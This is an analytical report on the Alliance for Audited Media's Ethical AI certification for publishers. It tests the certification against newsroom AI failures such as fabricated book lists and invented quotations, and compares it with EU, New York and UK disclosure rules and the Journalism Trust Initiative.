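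Editor & Publisher (E&P) already had a public *AI Editorial Policy*, which was online by November 2025. In it, the magazine says it uses tools such as ChatGPT to write first drafts of articles from material it has gathered, including interview transcripts and previously published work. Editors then review every article for accuracy, quality and tone. E&P says it doesn't use AI as a primary source or to replace its journalists' judgement.

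This account is franker than many readers might expect from a magazine about journalism, and it shows what AAM's seal permits. If E&P's editors work as thoroughly as the policy describes, their AI-drafted articles do not count as synthetic copy and probably need no label. A reader could therefore see the seal on E&P's website, open an article and have no way of knowing that ChatGPT wrote the first draft. Even a reader who found the policy would learn only that E&P sometimes works this way.

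AAM might judge such an article differently if it carried a reporter's byline, because that could mislead readers about who wrote it. The guide does not cover bylines.

### What the review changed

Peck told AAM that one of the most valuable parts of the process was looking past the written policies to see "how our practices really worked". Peck also said that E&P already had a strong foundation, and that the review helped it find areas to refine and get its staff to agree.

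E&P has not said publicly what it refined, though a comparison of its 2025 policy with AAM's controls suggests some candidates:

- The policy covers the drafting of articles but does not mention AI images, audio or video, which E&P would have to disclose if it uses them.
- E&P promises to keep updating its practices but does not commit to a yearly review.
- The policy has no rule for labelling individual articles.
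- It gives a general email address for questions and does not mention an AI Disclosure Lead, though AAM does not require companies to publish the name.

E&P may have addressed some of these points in internal documents long before the audit. Without a list of changes, outsiders cannot tell whether AAM found a serious problem or only tidied the wording. E&P could settle this by publishing a short before-and-after account, which would also help the publishers it hopes will follow.

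### E&P's relationship with AAM

AAM did not state in its announcement whether E&P is a member, and it is unclear whether the magazine pays AAM. E&P may have obtained the certification through membership, which would not be unusual. AAM might also have waived its fee or made a separate arrangement.

The two organisations have promoted the programme together. E&P's publisher, Mike Blinder, said the magazine wanted to undergo the same review it was "encouraging other publishers to consider". E&P then talked to AAM about its experience, and AAM published *3 AI Governance Lessons from Editor & Publisher’s Ethical AI Certification* for other publishers.

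E&P was an especially useful first publisher for AAM because its readers run the companies that AAM hopes to certify, so AAM had a reason to want the magazine to pass. There is no evidence that AAM lowered its requirements, but a fuller public report would make this easier to judge. If E&P reports on AAM or a competing certificate, it should tell readers that it holds AAM's seal and has promoted the programme.

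### One seal for two kinds of business

AAM's glossary gives a single definition of the certification, whatever the company does. The differences between the first two holders are large:

| | Integral Ad Science | Editor & Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Certification announced | 29 July 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
| Known use of AI | Judging pages, visitors and attention to advertisements | Drafting articles |
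| Human oversight, as the company describes it | Data scientists monitor data and results, and can intervene | Editors review every article |
| AAM's bias control | Applies, if IAS trains its own models | Probably does not apply |
| Rules taken from the IAB | Not yet in the framework | In the framework |
| Other AI certificates | TrustArc and ISO/IEC 42001 | None mentioned |

Human oversight is the clearest example. An E&P editor can read an article before readers see it. Nobody at IAS can check three million interactions a second, so its data scientists watch for unusual patterns and correct the system afterwards. Each approach is reasonable for its business. But an advertiser who took "human oversight" to mean that a person approves each decision, as E&P's policy says happens there, would be wrong about IAS.

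Advertisers can still learn from the seal that AAM concluded the company met its requirements when it was certified, which is useful if they have no time to question every supplier.

An advertiser cannot conclude from the seal that IAS correctly identifies unsuitable pages, or that E&P's articles are free of AI-generated text. To choose between two certified companies, the advertiser would need to ask each one for its certification report and find out when AAM last reviewed the company and which products or publications the review covered. A certified company could easily answer these questions, so a refusal would be relevant to the choice.

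### How many companies have passed

Two certified companies are publicly known, but there may be more. AAM called E&P the first publisher to pass, not the second company, so it may have certified other technology companies or agencies without a press release. Buyers can check a particular company with the Ethical AI filter in *The Assurance List*, AAM's online directory of audited companies. AAM's web page for the certification gives no total, and in late November 2026 the only client it quoted was IAS.

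No British company appears to have earned the certificate through ABC yet. ABC's summary of the partnership names none, though just over five weeks had passed since the announcement. Even IAS, which already had two other AI certificates, was not certified until 15 weeks after AAM launched the programme.

No certified publishers were announced in the first 16 months. Cost may have deterred some until AAM included the certification in membership, and others may have lacked the staff or seen no demand from advertisers. If the requirements are strict, several publishers may still be working to meet them. These explanations suggest very different things about the seal's value, but outsiders can't tell which are right without figures on applications.

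Nearly all the evidence about both certifications comes from AAM and the certified companies, which benefit when the seal looks valuable. The trade press has added little. Knowles, for instance, largely restates the announcement about IAS and quotes only IAS and AAM. The basic facts are probably reliable, since neither company would gain much by inventing a certificate that anyone could look up. Claims about how thorough the audits were deserve more caution, because no outsider has published an assessment of either audit.

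Neither company is a general newspaper or broadcaster. The programme has therefore not yet had a public test at the kind of publisher where AI errors would reach the largest audience, such as a daily newspaper with hundreds of journalists, several websites and regular outside contributors.

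## Three newsroom AI failures tested against the certification's rules

Several well-known publishers have already made serious mistakes with AI, so AAM's rules can be tested against them without waiting for a large newspaper to apply. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of these mistakes in *AI in journalism* for Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists. The cases range from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times.

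None of the publishers discussed here held AAM's certificate at the time, and AAM adopted the IAB's labelling rules only after the 2025 failures. Any assessment of how the certificate would have performed is therefore a judgement.

### The summer reading list

In May 2025 two American newspapers recommended novels that did not exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a 56-page supplement called "Heat Index" on Thursday 15 May, and the Chicago Sun-Times carried a 64-page edition the following Sunday. Only five of the 15 books on the supplement's summer reading list were real, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. One of the invented titles was *The Last Algorithm*, supposedly a thriller by Andy Weir about an AI system that secretly influences world events.

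The supplement came from King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics and columns to newspapers. Its freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, told the technology site 404 Media that AI had generated the list. *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) quotes him as saying that he normally checked such material but had not done so this time. 404 Media also found an article on hammocks that quoted a professor of leisure studies whom the site could not trace.

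Nobody at the Sun-Times' owner, Chicago Public Media, read the supplement before publication. A spokesman, Victor Lim, said the company had never reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed the supplier had its own editorial process, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* explains that the newspaper's circulation department had made the deal to save money. The chief executive, Melissa Bell, later admitted to approving more of these editions without "deeply" investigating them, according to Telander, in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reported that it was not clear who at King Features was responsible for editing Buscaglia's work.

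A book blogger known as Tina TBR spotted the fake titles and posted a photograph of the list on the evening of Monday 19 May, four days after the Inquirer's edition came out. Someone reposted the picture on Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, and the Sun-Times put out its first statement at 9:19. Bell had at first thought the photograph was "an AI-generated joke".

The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and did not charge subscribers for it. It also now requires licensed material to state its source and go through a new standards team that includes newsroom editors. The Inquirer also removed the supplement and said it was looking for ways to improve its vetting. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia.

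The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reports that the paper already had a policy against using AI to produce content. Chicago Public Media had only a draft policy. This difference did not affect what readers received, because neither newsroom helped produce or edit the supplement.

### The articles by Margaux Blanchard

In 2025 someone using the name Margaux Blanchard placed articles with at least six British and American publications, according to Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*. The publications included Wired, Business Insider, SFGate and the magazine of Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression. Most of the articles named people whose details Press Gazette could not verify. Wired's article, about couples who married inside games such as Minecraft,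 cited a Chicago wedding officiant who does not appear to exist.

The evidence of AI use varies. Wired concluded that its article was an AI fabrication, and Index on Censorship said that its article "appears to have been written by AI". *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025) reports that Jamie Heller, Business Insider's editor-in-chief, told staff that a contributor had misrepresented their identity. Missing that would be a serious failure of checking even if the contributor had not used AI.

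Wired should generally give articles by first-time contributors a full fact-check and a final edit from a senior editor, but it gave this one neither, as it acknowledged in a statement quoted in Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. Wired became suspicious only after publication, when the writer could not complete its payment forms and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both judged that a person had probably written it. Wired established the truth by looking more closely at the details and questioning the writer further. It withdrew the article in May, two weeks after publication.

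Most of the other publications acted in August, after Press Gazette contacted them. Press Gazette had learned of Blanchard from Jacob Furedi, editor of a new magazine called Dispatch. Blanchard had offered Furedi a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado, but Furedi found that the town did not exist. Another editor turned down a vague pitch from Blanchard and made up an example of a suitable story. Blanchard replied with a plan to interview the invented person in it.

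Business Insider seems to have found the largest problem. It removed 38 more essays in early September, in addition to the two by Blanchard, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot excerpted. Heller said Business Insider had strengthened its verification. Wired said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat, and Index on Censorship began reviewing its processes. Naked Politics, a small British site that had paid Blanchard £75, consulted its press regulator and took its article down.

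### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article that quoted a source as saying things an AI tool had made up. By Sunday the site had retracted the article and, in its *Editor's Note* (2026), called the episode "a serious failure of our standards".

Language models can make this kind of mistake when asked to pull quotations from a long document. They may return a paraphrase in quotation marks, which looks like a real quotation. Editors can catch the error by comparing each quotation with the source, and evidently nobody at Ars Technica did this carefully enough.

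Ars Technica already had a written AI policy, which it said the article had broken. The site had also reported for years on the risks of relying too heavily on AI. It reviewed its recent work, found no other problems and concluded that the incident appeared to be isolated.

The Wisconsin State Journal had made a similar mistake in July 2025 but seems to have been much less prepared. Its Sunday front page carried a report on a development plan for downtown Madison, with quotations from a source that AI had invented. The newspaper replaced the report the same day and fired the reporter, Audrey Korte. According to Shreiner's *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*, Korte had used Microsoft's Copilot, which the newspaper's owner had installed on her work computer. Korte said the newspaper had given her no training and no written AI policy. The newspaper called her use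 of AI unauthorised, which implies that it had some rule, but if Korte is right, it never gave her that rule in writing.

### The controls one by one

AAM requires AI policies, but at least four of the organisations in these cases had failures despite having one: the Inquirer, King Features, Ars Technica and Wired. Wired was among the first publishers to issue AI guidelines, according to a Wall Street Journal executive in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026). Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish publisher Zetland, told CJR that the company's policy was "not at all important" and that probably nobody looked at it.

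I would not go that far on this evidence. Failures become news, but nobody can count the mistakes that a policy prevents, because they go unreported.

The policy control would also have stopped the Sun-Times from earning a certificate while its policy was a draft. But the Inquirer's experience suggests that finishing the policy would not have kept the reading list out of the newspaper. A yearly policy review would not have kept it out either, unless someone had asked about supplements bought from other companies.

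A general disclosure of AI use would not have prevented any of these errors and could have made some worse. If the Inquirer had told readers that it did not publish AI-generated articles, it would have misinformed them in good faith.

The labelling control has a similar weakness. The reading list seems to fit AAM's definition of synthetic copy, and Blanchard's articles may well fit it too, so both would have needed labels. The publishers could not have added them because they did not know that AI was involved. AAM's advice on label format does not solve this problem, and provenance metadata would hardly help with text that a freelancer pastes into an email.

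Oddly, the list of content that needs a label covers invented speech in a synthetic voice but not invented written quotations like those in Ars Technica. Those quotations would probably fall under AAM's general test, since they misled readers about what a real person had said. Even so, a label would have been the wrong remedy, because no editor should knowingly print a false quotation, even one marked "AI-generated".

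Human oversight is the most relevant control, and it clearly covers a reporter who uses AI to gather quotations. But Ars Technica could have passed an audit by describing a sensible editing process and still made the mistake when someone did not follow it.

It is less clear whether the oversight control covers the reading list and Blanchard's articles. AAM applies the control to "AI processes", and the publishers could say they had none because they bought finished work. A strict auditor could reply that a publisher cannot know whether work is free of AI unless someone checks it. The auditor's interpretation is better for readers, and AAM should say in its guide which interpretation it uses.

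The AI Disclosure Lead might have helped the Sun-Times a little by training the circulation department to ask suppliers about AI. The editor at Wired had no reason to consult anyone, because nothing had seemed suspicious during editing.

Training would probably have done more against Blanchard. Furedi thought at once that the pitch sounded like ChatGPT, and other editors exposed suspicious pitches with a quick web search. Most editors could learn these checks in an hour. AAM requires training on AI risks but does not mention fake contributors. Training would also have been useful at the Wisconsin State Journal, if Korte's account is right, but Ars Technica's staff probably did not need another warning that AI makes things up.

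The controls on rights, bias and consumer privacy had no real bearing on any of these failures.

### Suppliers and freelancers

The risk control in the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) guide comes closest to covering outside suppliers. It calls for contingency plans for failures in "third-party data or AI systems deemed to be high-risk". But a supplement full of articles is not obviously data, and King Features was not supplying an AI system. Elsewhere in the guide, AAM refers more loosely to "high-risk AI or third-party failures", which might include a failure by a syndicator.

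Even under the looser wording, someone has to decide that the supplier is high-risk. The Inquirer had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King Features for more than 40 years, according to Bauder, and would probably have considered it one of its safer suppliers. A contingency plan also takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so it would not have removed the invented books, though it might have shortened the three and a quarter hours between the Bluesky post and the Sun-Times' first statement.

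Publishers need different protections against careless suppliers and dishonest ones. Buscaglia admitted using AI when a reporter asked, so he might have told an editor the truth if asked before publication. A contract requiring writers to declare AI use, combined with a few fact checks, could well have caught the fake titles in the reading list. An editor who looked up three of the 15 titles at random would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one fake.

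Blanchard would presumably have signed any declaration. The only protection against such a writer is to confirm that the writer and the people in the article exist. Two detection tools failed to flag the Wired article, so AAM should not accept such software as a publisher's main safeguard.

The Sun-Times' new rule on licensed material is stricter than AAM's guide, which does not expressly require an editor to review such material. AAM could adopt the same rule without much difficulty. It could also encourage syndicators to apply for the certificate. King Features would have met the policy control easily, but it would also have had to show who checked its writers' work, and doing so might have exposed the problem before any newspaper bought the supplement.

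### What a yearly review would have found

AAM's reviewers would quickly have found that the Sun-Times's policy was unfinished. They would probably have missed the supplements that no editor had read, since they would not ask for a contract with a comics syndicator. But an auditor could easily have found this weakness by asking which pages reached readers without an editor seeing them.

Wired's written rules would have looked sound to an auditor. Finding the weakness would have required choosing several articles by new contributors and asking for their fact-checking records. Business Insider's problem was larger, so even a modest check of its first-person essays might have found an author whose identity could not be verified. But AAM's sample would not have included these articles, because neither publisher had identified them as AI-generated.

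A review would have been least likely to help at Ars Technica. Suppose a site publishes 5,000 articles a year and one contains invented quotations. An auditor who checked every quotation in 60 random articles would have about a 1% chance of finding the invented ones. Regular checks by the site's own editors are the only realistic defence against such a rare error.

At the Wisconsin State Journal, by contrast, an auditor might have found the problem from the documents alone. If Korte's account is accurate, an auditor who asked for training records would have found a gap, and AAM would have withheld the certificate until the newspaper fixed it.

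The table gives a judgement of how certification would have affected each case.

| Failure | Most relevant control | Likely effect of certification |
|---|---|---|
| Reading list, Chicago Sun-Times | AI policies | No certificate until the policy was finished, but the list could still have appeared afterwards |
| Reading list, Philadelphia Inquirer | Risk management | Perhaps a faster response, but little chance of prevention |
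| Margaux Blanchard articles | Human oversight and training | Somewhat lower risk, though a certified publisher could still have been fooled |
| Invented quotations, Ars Technica | Human oversight | Little, since the site already had a policy and knew the risks |
| Invented source, Wisconsin State Journal | AI policies and training | Probably the largest benefit, if staff had no training or written policy |

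## What disclosure laws require of media companies

AAM expects a certified company to know which laws apply to its use of AI. Which labelling laws apply depends heavily on where its audience is. The European Union has required labels on some AI content since August 2026, New York has a narrow law on advertisements, and the United Kingdom appears to have no general labelling duty.

### Deepfakes under the EU's AI Act

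Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets different transparency rules for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally and decides how to use it. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that writes articles with ChatGPT is a deployer.

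Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on AI output. Deployers must label deepfakes and some text about matters of public interest. A newspaper can be both a deployer and a provider. It probably becomes a provider if it retrains an existing chatbot on its archive and offers the result to readers under its own name.

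The legal definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an image, video or recording can qualify if it realistically shows someone or something that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic picture of an invented mayor could therefore be a deepfake, even if the publisher did not mean to deceive anyone. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because no such creature could plausibly exist.

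AAM's general test is whether content could mislead a reasonable consumer. The Commission tells deployers to consider everyone they can expect to see the content, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI. An image that needs no label under AAM's test could therefore still need one in the EU.

Minor edits such as colour correction, noise reduction or removing a passer-by usually don't create a deepfake. An advertiser can also put a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape, as long as the picture doesn't mislead people about the car. The Commission is more cautious about journalism, where substantial AI editing of a photograph's background may affect whether readers can trust the image. AAM's rules leave the case of the Harbour Gazette's riverbank photograph with an AI-filled sky unclear. In the EU, the answer would depend on how much the edit changed the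 scene.

Publishers outside the EU may also have to comply. The rules cover a deployer that foresees people in the EU using its AI output, and the Commission counts posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example. The rules do not cover content that reaches the EU through channels the publisher could neither foresee nor control. A British newspaper with readers in Ireland should probably assume Article 50 applies to its website.

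### When an editor's approval replaces a label

The rule on text covers only what a company publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission counts among these politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment and consumer safety, along with economic, scientific and cultural developments that may be publicly debated. One of its examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Sport is not on the list, so the Gazette's unedited reports on amateur football would probably need no label under EU law, although AAM requires one.

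Even text on these subjects needs no label if it has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" (European Commission, *Article 50*) and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission interprets the exemption fairly strictly. Reviewers must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or the existence of an editorial policy does not count. The publisher should also make it easy to find who is responsible and how to contact them.

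The exemption ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. For example, if an editor approves an article and an AI tool then rewrites it for the newspaper's app, the new version needs either its own review or a label.

The Commission's standard is stricter than AAM's control on human oversight. If a newspaper used AI to write an article on a planning dispute and nobody checked the quotations against the source, the newspaper could still pass AAM's audit but would struggle to show that it had met the Commission's standard.

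The exemption may be easier to use in practice than the guidelines suggest. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission also lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes. An authority that doubted a newspaper's checks would have to look into what an editor did with a particular article, which could be difficult if the newspaper kept few records.

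Where a label is required, people must be able to notice it when they first see or hear the content. Neither a line in the terms of use nor machine-readable metadata is enough. The general disclosure that AAM requires would therefore not meet this duty on its own. AAM's optional advice on label format would help a publisher comply, but in the EU clear labels are compulsory.

### Dates, fines and the code of practice

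Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed only one part of it. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. That deadline has passed, and publishers had no extra time for their own labels.

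Publishers don't have to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August. The rule for text depends on the publication date, so an article generated in July and published in September would need a label unless the exemption applied.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A media group with a turnover of €2 billion could in theory face a fine of €60 million, while a local publisher with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €60,000. Authorities must keep fines proportionate, so the fine for a single missing label should be far below the maximum.

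Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drew up the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate for showing compliance.

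If a company signs the code, authorities will focus on whether the company follows it, and they may take its commitments into account when they set a fine. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in another way. The Commission expects such a company to compare its measures with the code's and warns that it may receive more requests for information.

For a publisher mainly worried about EU law, the code is probably a better starting point than AAM's certificate. However, a company can sign the code without an outside auditor first checking its work, so readers and advertisers may learn less from a signature than from an audit.

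### Synthetic performers in New York advertisements

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on synthetic performers on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). The law took effect on 9 June 2026.

Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8420-A* (2025), a business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer that it actually knows is in the advertisement. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that is meant to look like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

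The law has several exemptions:

- audio advertisements;
- advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words;
- advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works, if the work uses the synthetic performer in a consistent way;
- newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other media that merely carry someone else's advertisement.

The definition also leaves out AI copies of recognisable people. An advertiser that replaced a famous actor with a digital twin would need to check other laws, including the state's civil rights law, which the new act leaves unchanged. AAM's rule is broader here because it requires a label for digital twins.

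The text is less clear about advertising agencies. It applies to a person who deals in a product and "produces or creates" an advertisement for it. When a retailer hires an agency, the retailer may not have created the advertisement and the agency does not sell the product, so neither clearly meets both conditions. It is sensible for their contract to specify who will add the disclosure.

The law covers any company whose advertisements reach consumers in New York, even if the company is based elsewhere, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law does not expressly let private individuals sue, so the state's attorney general will probably enforce it.

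### New York's bill on AI-generated news

The FAIR News Act would go much further than the advertising law. Senator Patricia Fahy first introduced it in July 2025. Fahy told fellow senators that, soon after she introduced the bill, an apparently AI-generated article falsely reported that it had passed, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). She and Assemblymember Nily Rozic, the bill's sponsors, promoted it in February 2026 in the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026).

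The New York legislature had passed the bill by 8 June 2026, according to *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), an announcement by the writers' union WGA East. The final version keeps only the duty to inform the public. The original version, on the New York State Senate's page *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025), also had sections on telling news workers about AI, overseeing AI systems and protecting jobs.

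The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". Audio content would need a spoken notice at the start. The bill covers newspapers, websites, newsletters, podcasts and broadcasters, and applies to sport, weather and entertainment as well as politics.

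New York would exempt only content that is eligible for copyright registration, whereas the EU exempts an article if an editor has approved it. American copyright law requires a human author, so an AI-written article would probably not be eligible if an editor checked it and changed nothing, but it might be if the editor rewrote most of it. It is hard to say how much rewriting would be enough, and a local newspaper could not realistically ask a copyright lawyer about every article.

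The attorney general could seek a court order against a publisher without proving that anyone was harmed. The penalties match those in the advertising law. If a court treated each article as a separate offence, a website with 200 unlabelled AI-written reports could owe $996,000.

The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that stations could be liable for accurate stories, and for stories from national or international suppliers whose use of AI they did not know about. The second objection seems strong to the extent that the bill, unlike the advertising law, does not require actual knowledge. A New York newspaper that bought a supplement like "Heat Index" could break the law without knowing AI had written any of it. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), a think tank commentary, adds that the burden would fall hardest on the smallest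 news outlets.

In early December 2026 it was unclear whether Hochul had signed or vetoed the FAIR News Act. According to *Full list* (Clark, 2026), she had finished work on a batch of bills on 23 November, signing 40 and vetoing 21. One of the vetoed bills would have required generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers. It is easy to confuse with the FAIR News Act, but it concerned companies that run AI systems, not news publishers.

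Hochul's reasons for that veto may still matter. The governor said the warning bill was too broad and might conflict with federal free speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Opponents of the news bill make a similar argument, and compulsory notices on journalism could be even harder to defend in court. However, Hochul signed the synthetic performer law and agreed to sign at least five bills in the November batch in return for later changes.

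The news bill would give publishers 60 days to prepare, so even if Hochul had signed it in late November, it would not take effect until January 2027. New York publishers should check the bill's status, but they can start recording which articles AI wrote before they know the outcome.

### British law and industry codes

The United Kingdom appears to have no general law requiring labels on AI content, but other laws can apply to particular uses of AI. For example, a misleading advertisement may break consumer law, and a company that enters customers' details into an AI tool must follow data protection law.

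The Advertising Standards Authority enforces the British advertising codes, which forbid misleading advertisements however they are made. The codes do not seem to require a label simply because an advertisement uses AI. An advertiser has to consider whether people would be misled without one. Sometimes a label would not solve the problem, such as when AI makes a face cream look more effective than it is.

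Press regulation also focuses mainly on accuracy. The Independent Press Standards Organisation, which regulates many of the largest newspapers, enforces a code that requires publishers to take care not to print inaccurate or misleading information or images. Impress, a smaller regulator, has accuracy rules too. Neither appears to require a label on every AI-written article. Publishers join these bodies voluntarily, so some British newspapers belong to neither.

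In February 2026 the Advertising Association, an industry body, published a voluntary guide to generative AI. It developed the guide through a taskforce led by government and industry, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The guide's eight principles overlap with AAM's eight pillars on several subjects, including transparency, personal data, bias and human oversight. The association also asks advertisers to consider the environmental effects of the AI tools they choose, which AAM does not.

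The guide recommends a risk-based approach to labels, focused mainly on preventing harm to consumers. It also recommends human oversight before publication, in proportion to the potential harm. A company following the guide could reasonably decide that a harmless AI-generated picture needs no label, even though AAM would require one if the picture looked real.

The guide builds on principles that ISBA and the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising published in 2023. British advertisers will therefore have one set of AI advice from their own trade bodies and another from ABC, the auditor that those bodies help control. ABC could reduce confusion by publishing a comparison of the two.

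### One news report and one advertisement

Suppose the Harbour Gazette uses AI to write a report on the council's decision to close a library. An editor checks the facts against the minutes and approves the text unchanged. The newspaper's website shows a video advertisement beside the report, in which a lifelike, AI-generated woman recommends a mattress. The mattress company made the video itself. Neither item has a label, and both are aimed at readers in all three places.

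| Rules | The approved news report | The advertisement with a synthetic actor |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | No label needed | The mattress company probably has to label it |
| New York, advertising law | Not covered | The mattress company has to disclose the actor |
| New York, news bill, if it becomes law | Label probably needed | Probably not covered |
| United Kingdom | No general duty to label | No general duty to label, but the advertisement must not mislead |
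| AAM's certificate | Probably no label needed | Label needed |

In the EU, the report is exempt from labeling because the editor checked it. If the editor had only skimmed it, the Gazette would need a label. Under New York's news bill, careful checking would not exempt the report, but a thorough rewrite might. If the bill became law, a certified Gazette could follow AAM's rules exactly and still break the New York rule.

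The certificate's answer for the report is only probable, because AAM's guide is ambiguous about AI text that an editor approves unchanged.

Both the EU and New York make the mattress company, not the Gazette, responsible for the disclosure in the advertisement. In the EU, the Gazette would be responsible if its own studio had used AI to make the video, because it would then be a deployer. If the mattress company had left all decisions about AI to an outside agency, the agency would be the deployer.

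A radio version would be exempt in New York, where the law doesn't cover audio advertisements, and AAM's appendix would probably not require a label for a voice that copies no real person. EU law covers audio as well as video, and a lifelike voice that passed for a real customer could well count as a deepfake. A company could therefore pass AAM's audit without labeling the voice and still break EU law.

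In Britain, what the woman says would matter more than whether she is AI-generated. If she only described the mattress, the advertisement might be acceptable without a label. If she said it had cured her back pain, viewers would reasonably take her for a real customer. The mattress company should remove that claim, since a small notice about AI would not make the testimonial genuine.

### Whether certification offers legal protection

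AAM's certificate gives a company no legal protection under any of these rules. Article 50 provides for approved codes of practice, but AAM's certification is not one. New York's advertising law and news bill contain no defence for certified companies. In Britain, a regulator that received a complaint would look at the article or advertisement itself.

The certificate could still help indirectly. A publisher that has prepared for AAM's audit should have written policies, training records and a named person in charge of labelling. These would help a publisher that had not signed the EU's code and had to explain how it complied. They might also reduce a fine, because the authorities consider whether a violation was negligent and how well the company cooperated.

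Most of this benefit comes from the records, and a company could keep them without paying for an audit. An outside auditor's report may make the records more convincing, but only if the audit covered the problem the regulator is investigating. For the Gazette's report on the library, a note of who checked it, which facts they verified and whether AI changed the text afterwards would be much better evidence than a general finding that the Gazette has human oversight. That finding would not prove that an editor checked the library report.

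Certification could sometimes worsen a company's legal position. New York's advertising law applies only to businesses that actually know about a synthetic performer, and a company with a good system for tracking AI would find it hard to claim ignorance. AAM's private management report could also cause trouble if it listed missing labels that the company never added. The news bill would let the attorney general issue subpoenas, which might cover such a report. These risks don't justify avoiding an audit, but they give companies a good reason to fix the problems the auditor finds.

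A company that wants both the certificate and legal compliance should start with the laws that cover its audience, then add AAM's requirements. It should also ask whether the auditor will test compliance with those laws or only confirm that the company has a process for following them. AAM's published controls suggest the latter.

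## Two other certifications: the Journalism Trust Initiative and ISO/IEC 42001

AAM's certificate is one of several that a media company can buy. The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) certifies how a newsroom runs itself and has a rule on labelling AI content. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI in any kind of organisation. For both, a higher body can check the auditors, but AAM's programme seems to lack one.

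### A standard for newsrooms

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a Paris-based press freedom organisation, proposed JTI as a form of self-regulation for news organisations. About 130 experts from journalism, regulation, advertising and technology platforms wrote the standard, and the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) published it in December 2019. The list of participants in CEN's *Journalism Trust Initiative* (2019) includes the BBC, the Associated Press, Google, Facebook and the British press regulators IPSO and Impress, but also the Russian broadcaster RT and the Russian embassy in France.

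The JTI standard is a workshop agreement, a quicker kind of document that the participants approve among themselves. It is not an official CEN standard, as its cover makes clear, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) did not write it. JTI calls it "ISO-type", which is easy to misread. AIB's *France Médias Monde renews JTI certification* (2025), for example, describes it as an international ISO standard.

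The standard has 18 clauses, which JTI breaks down into 130 criteria. The first half covers a newsroom's identity, including its owners, managers and sources of income. The second half covers how it works, including its editorial guidelines, corrections, complaints and training. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, a newsroom must list its sources of revenue from largest to smallest, but is only advised to train its staff in its editorial guidelines. AAM's guide would be easier to apply if it used the same convention.

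### From questionnaire to certificate

A newsroom starts by answering the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) questionnaire online. According to JTI's *FAQ*, this takes a couple of hours, but a newsroom that gathers evidence and looks for gaps in its practices often needs several days to a few weeks. It can then publish its answers as a public transparency report, and some newsrooms stop at this step.

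Certification requires an outside audit. Neither RSF nor JTI carries out audits, so the newsroom chooses and contracts with a certification firm. The auditor reviews the newsroom's answers and marks each clause as approved or in need of revision. The Journalism Trust Initiative's *Transparency Report Submitted!* explains that the auditor may also ask for supporting documents, which stay private. A newsroom that has already closed its gaps should need no more than a month. If it passes, its transparency report becomes its certificate.

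Readers can therefore see a certified newsroom's own answers to each clause, whereas AAM's certificate does not describe how a company meets each control.

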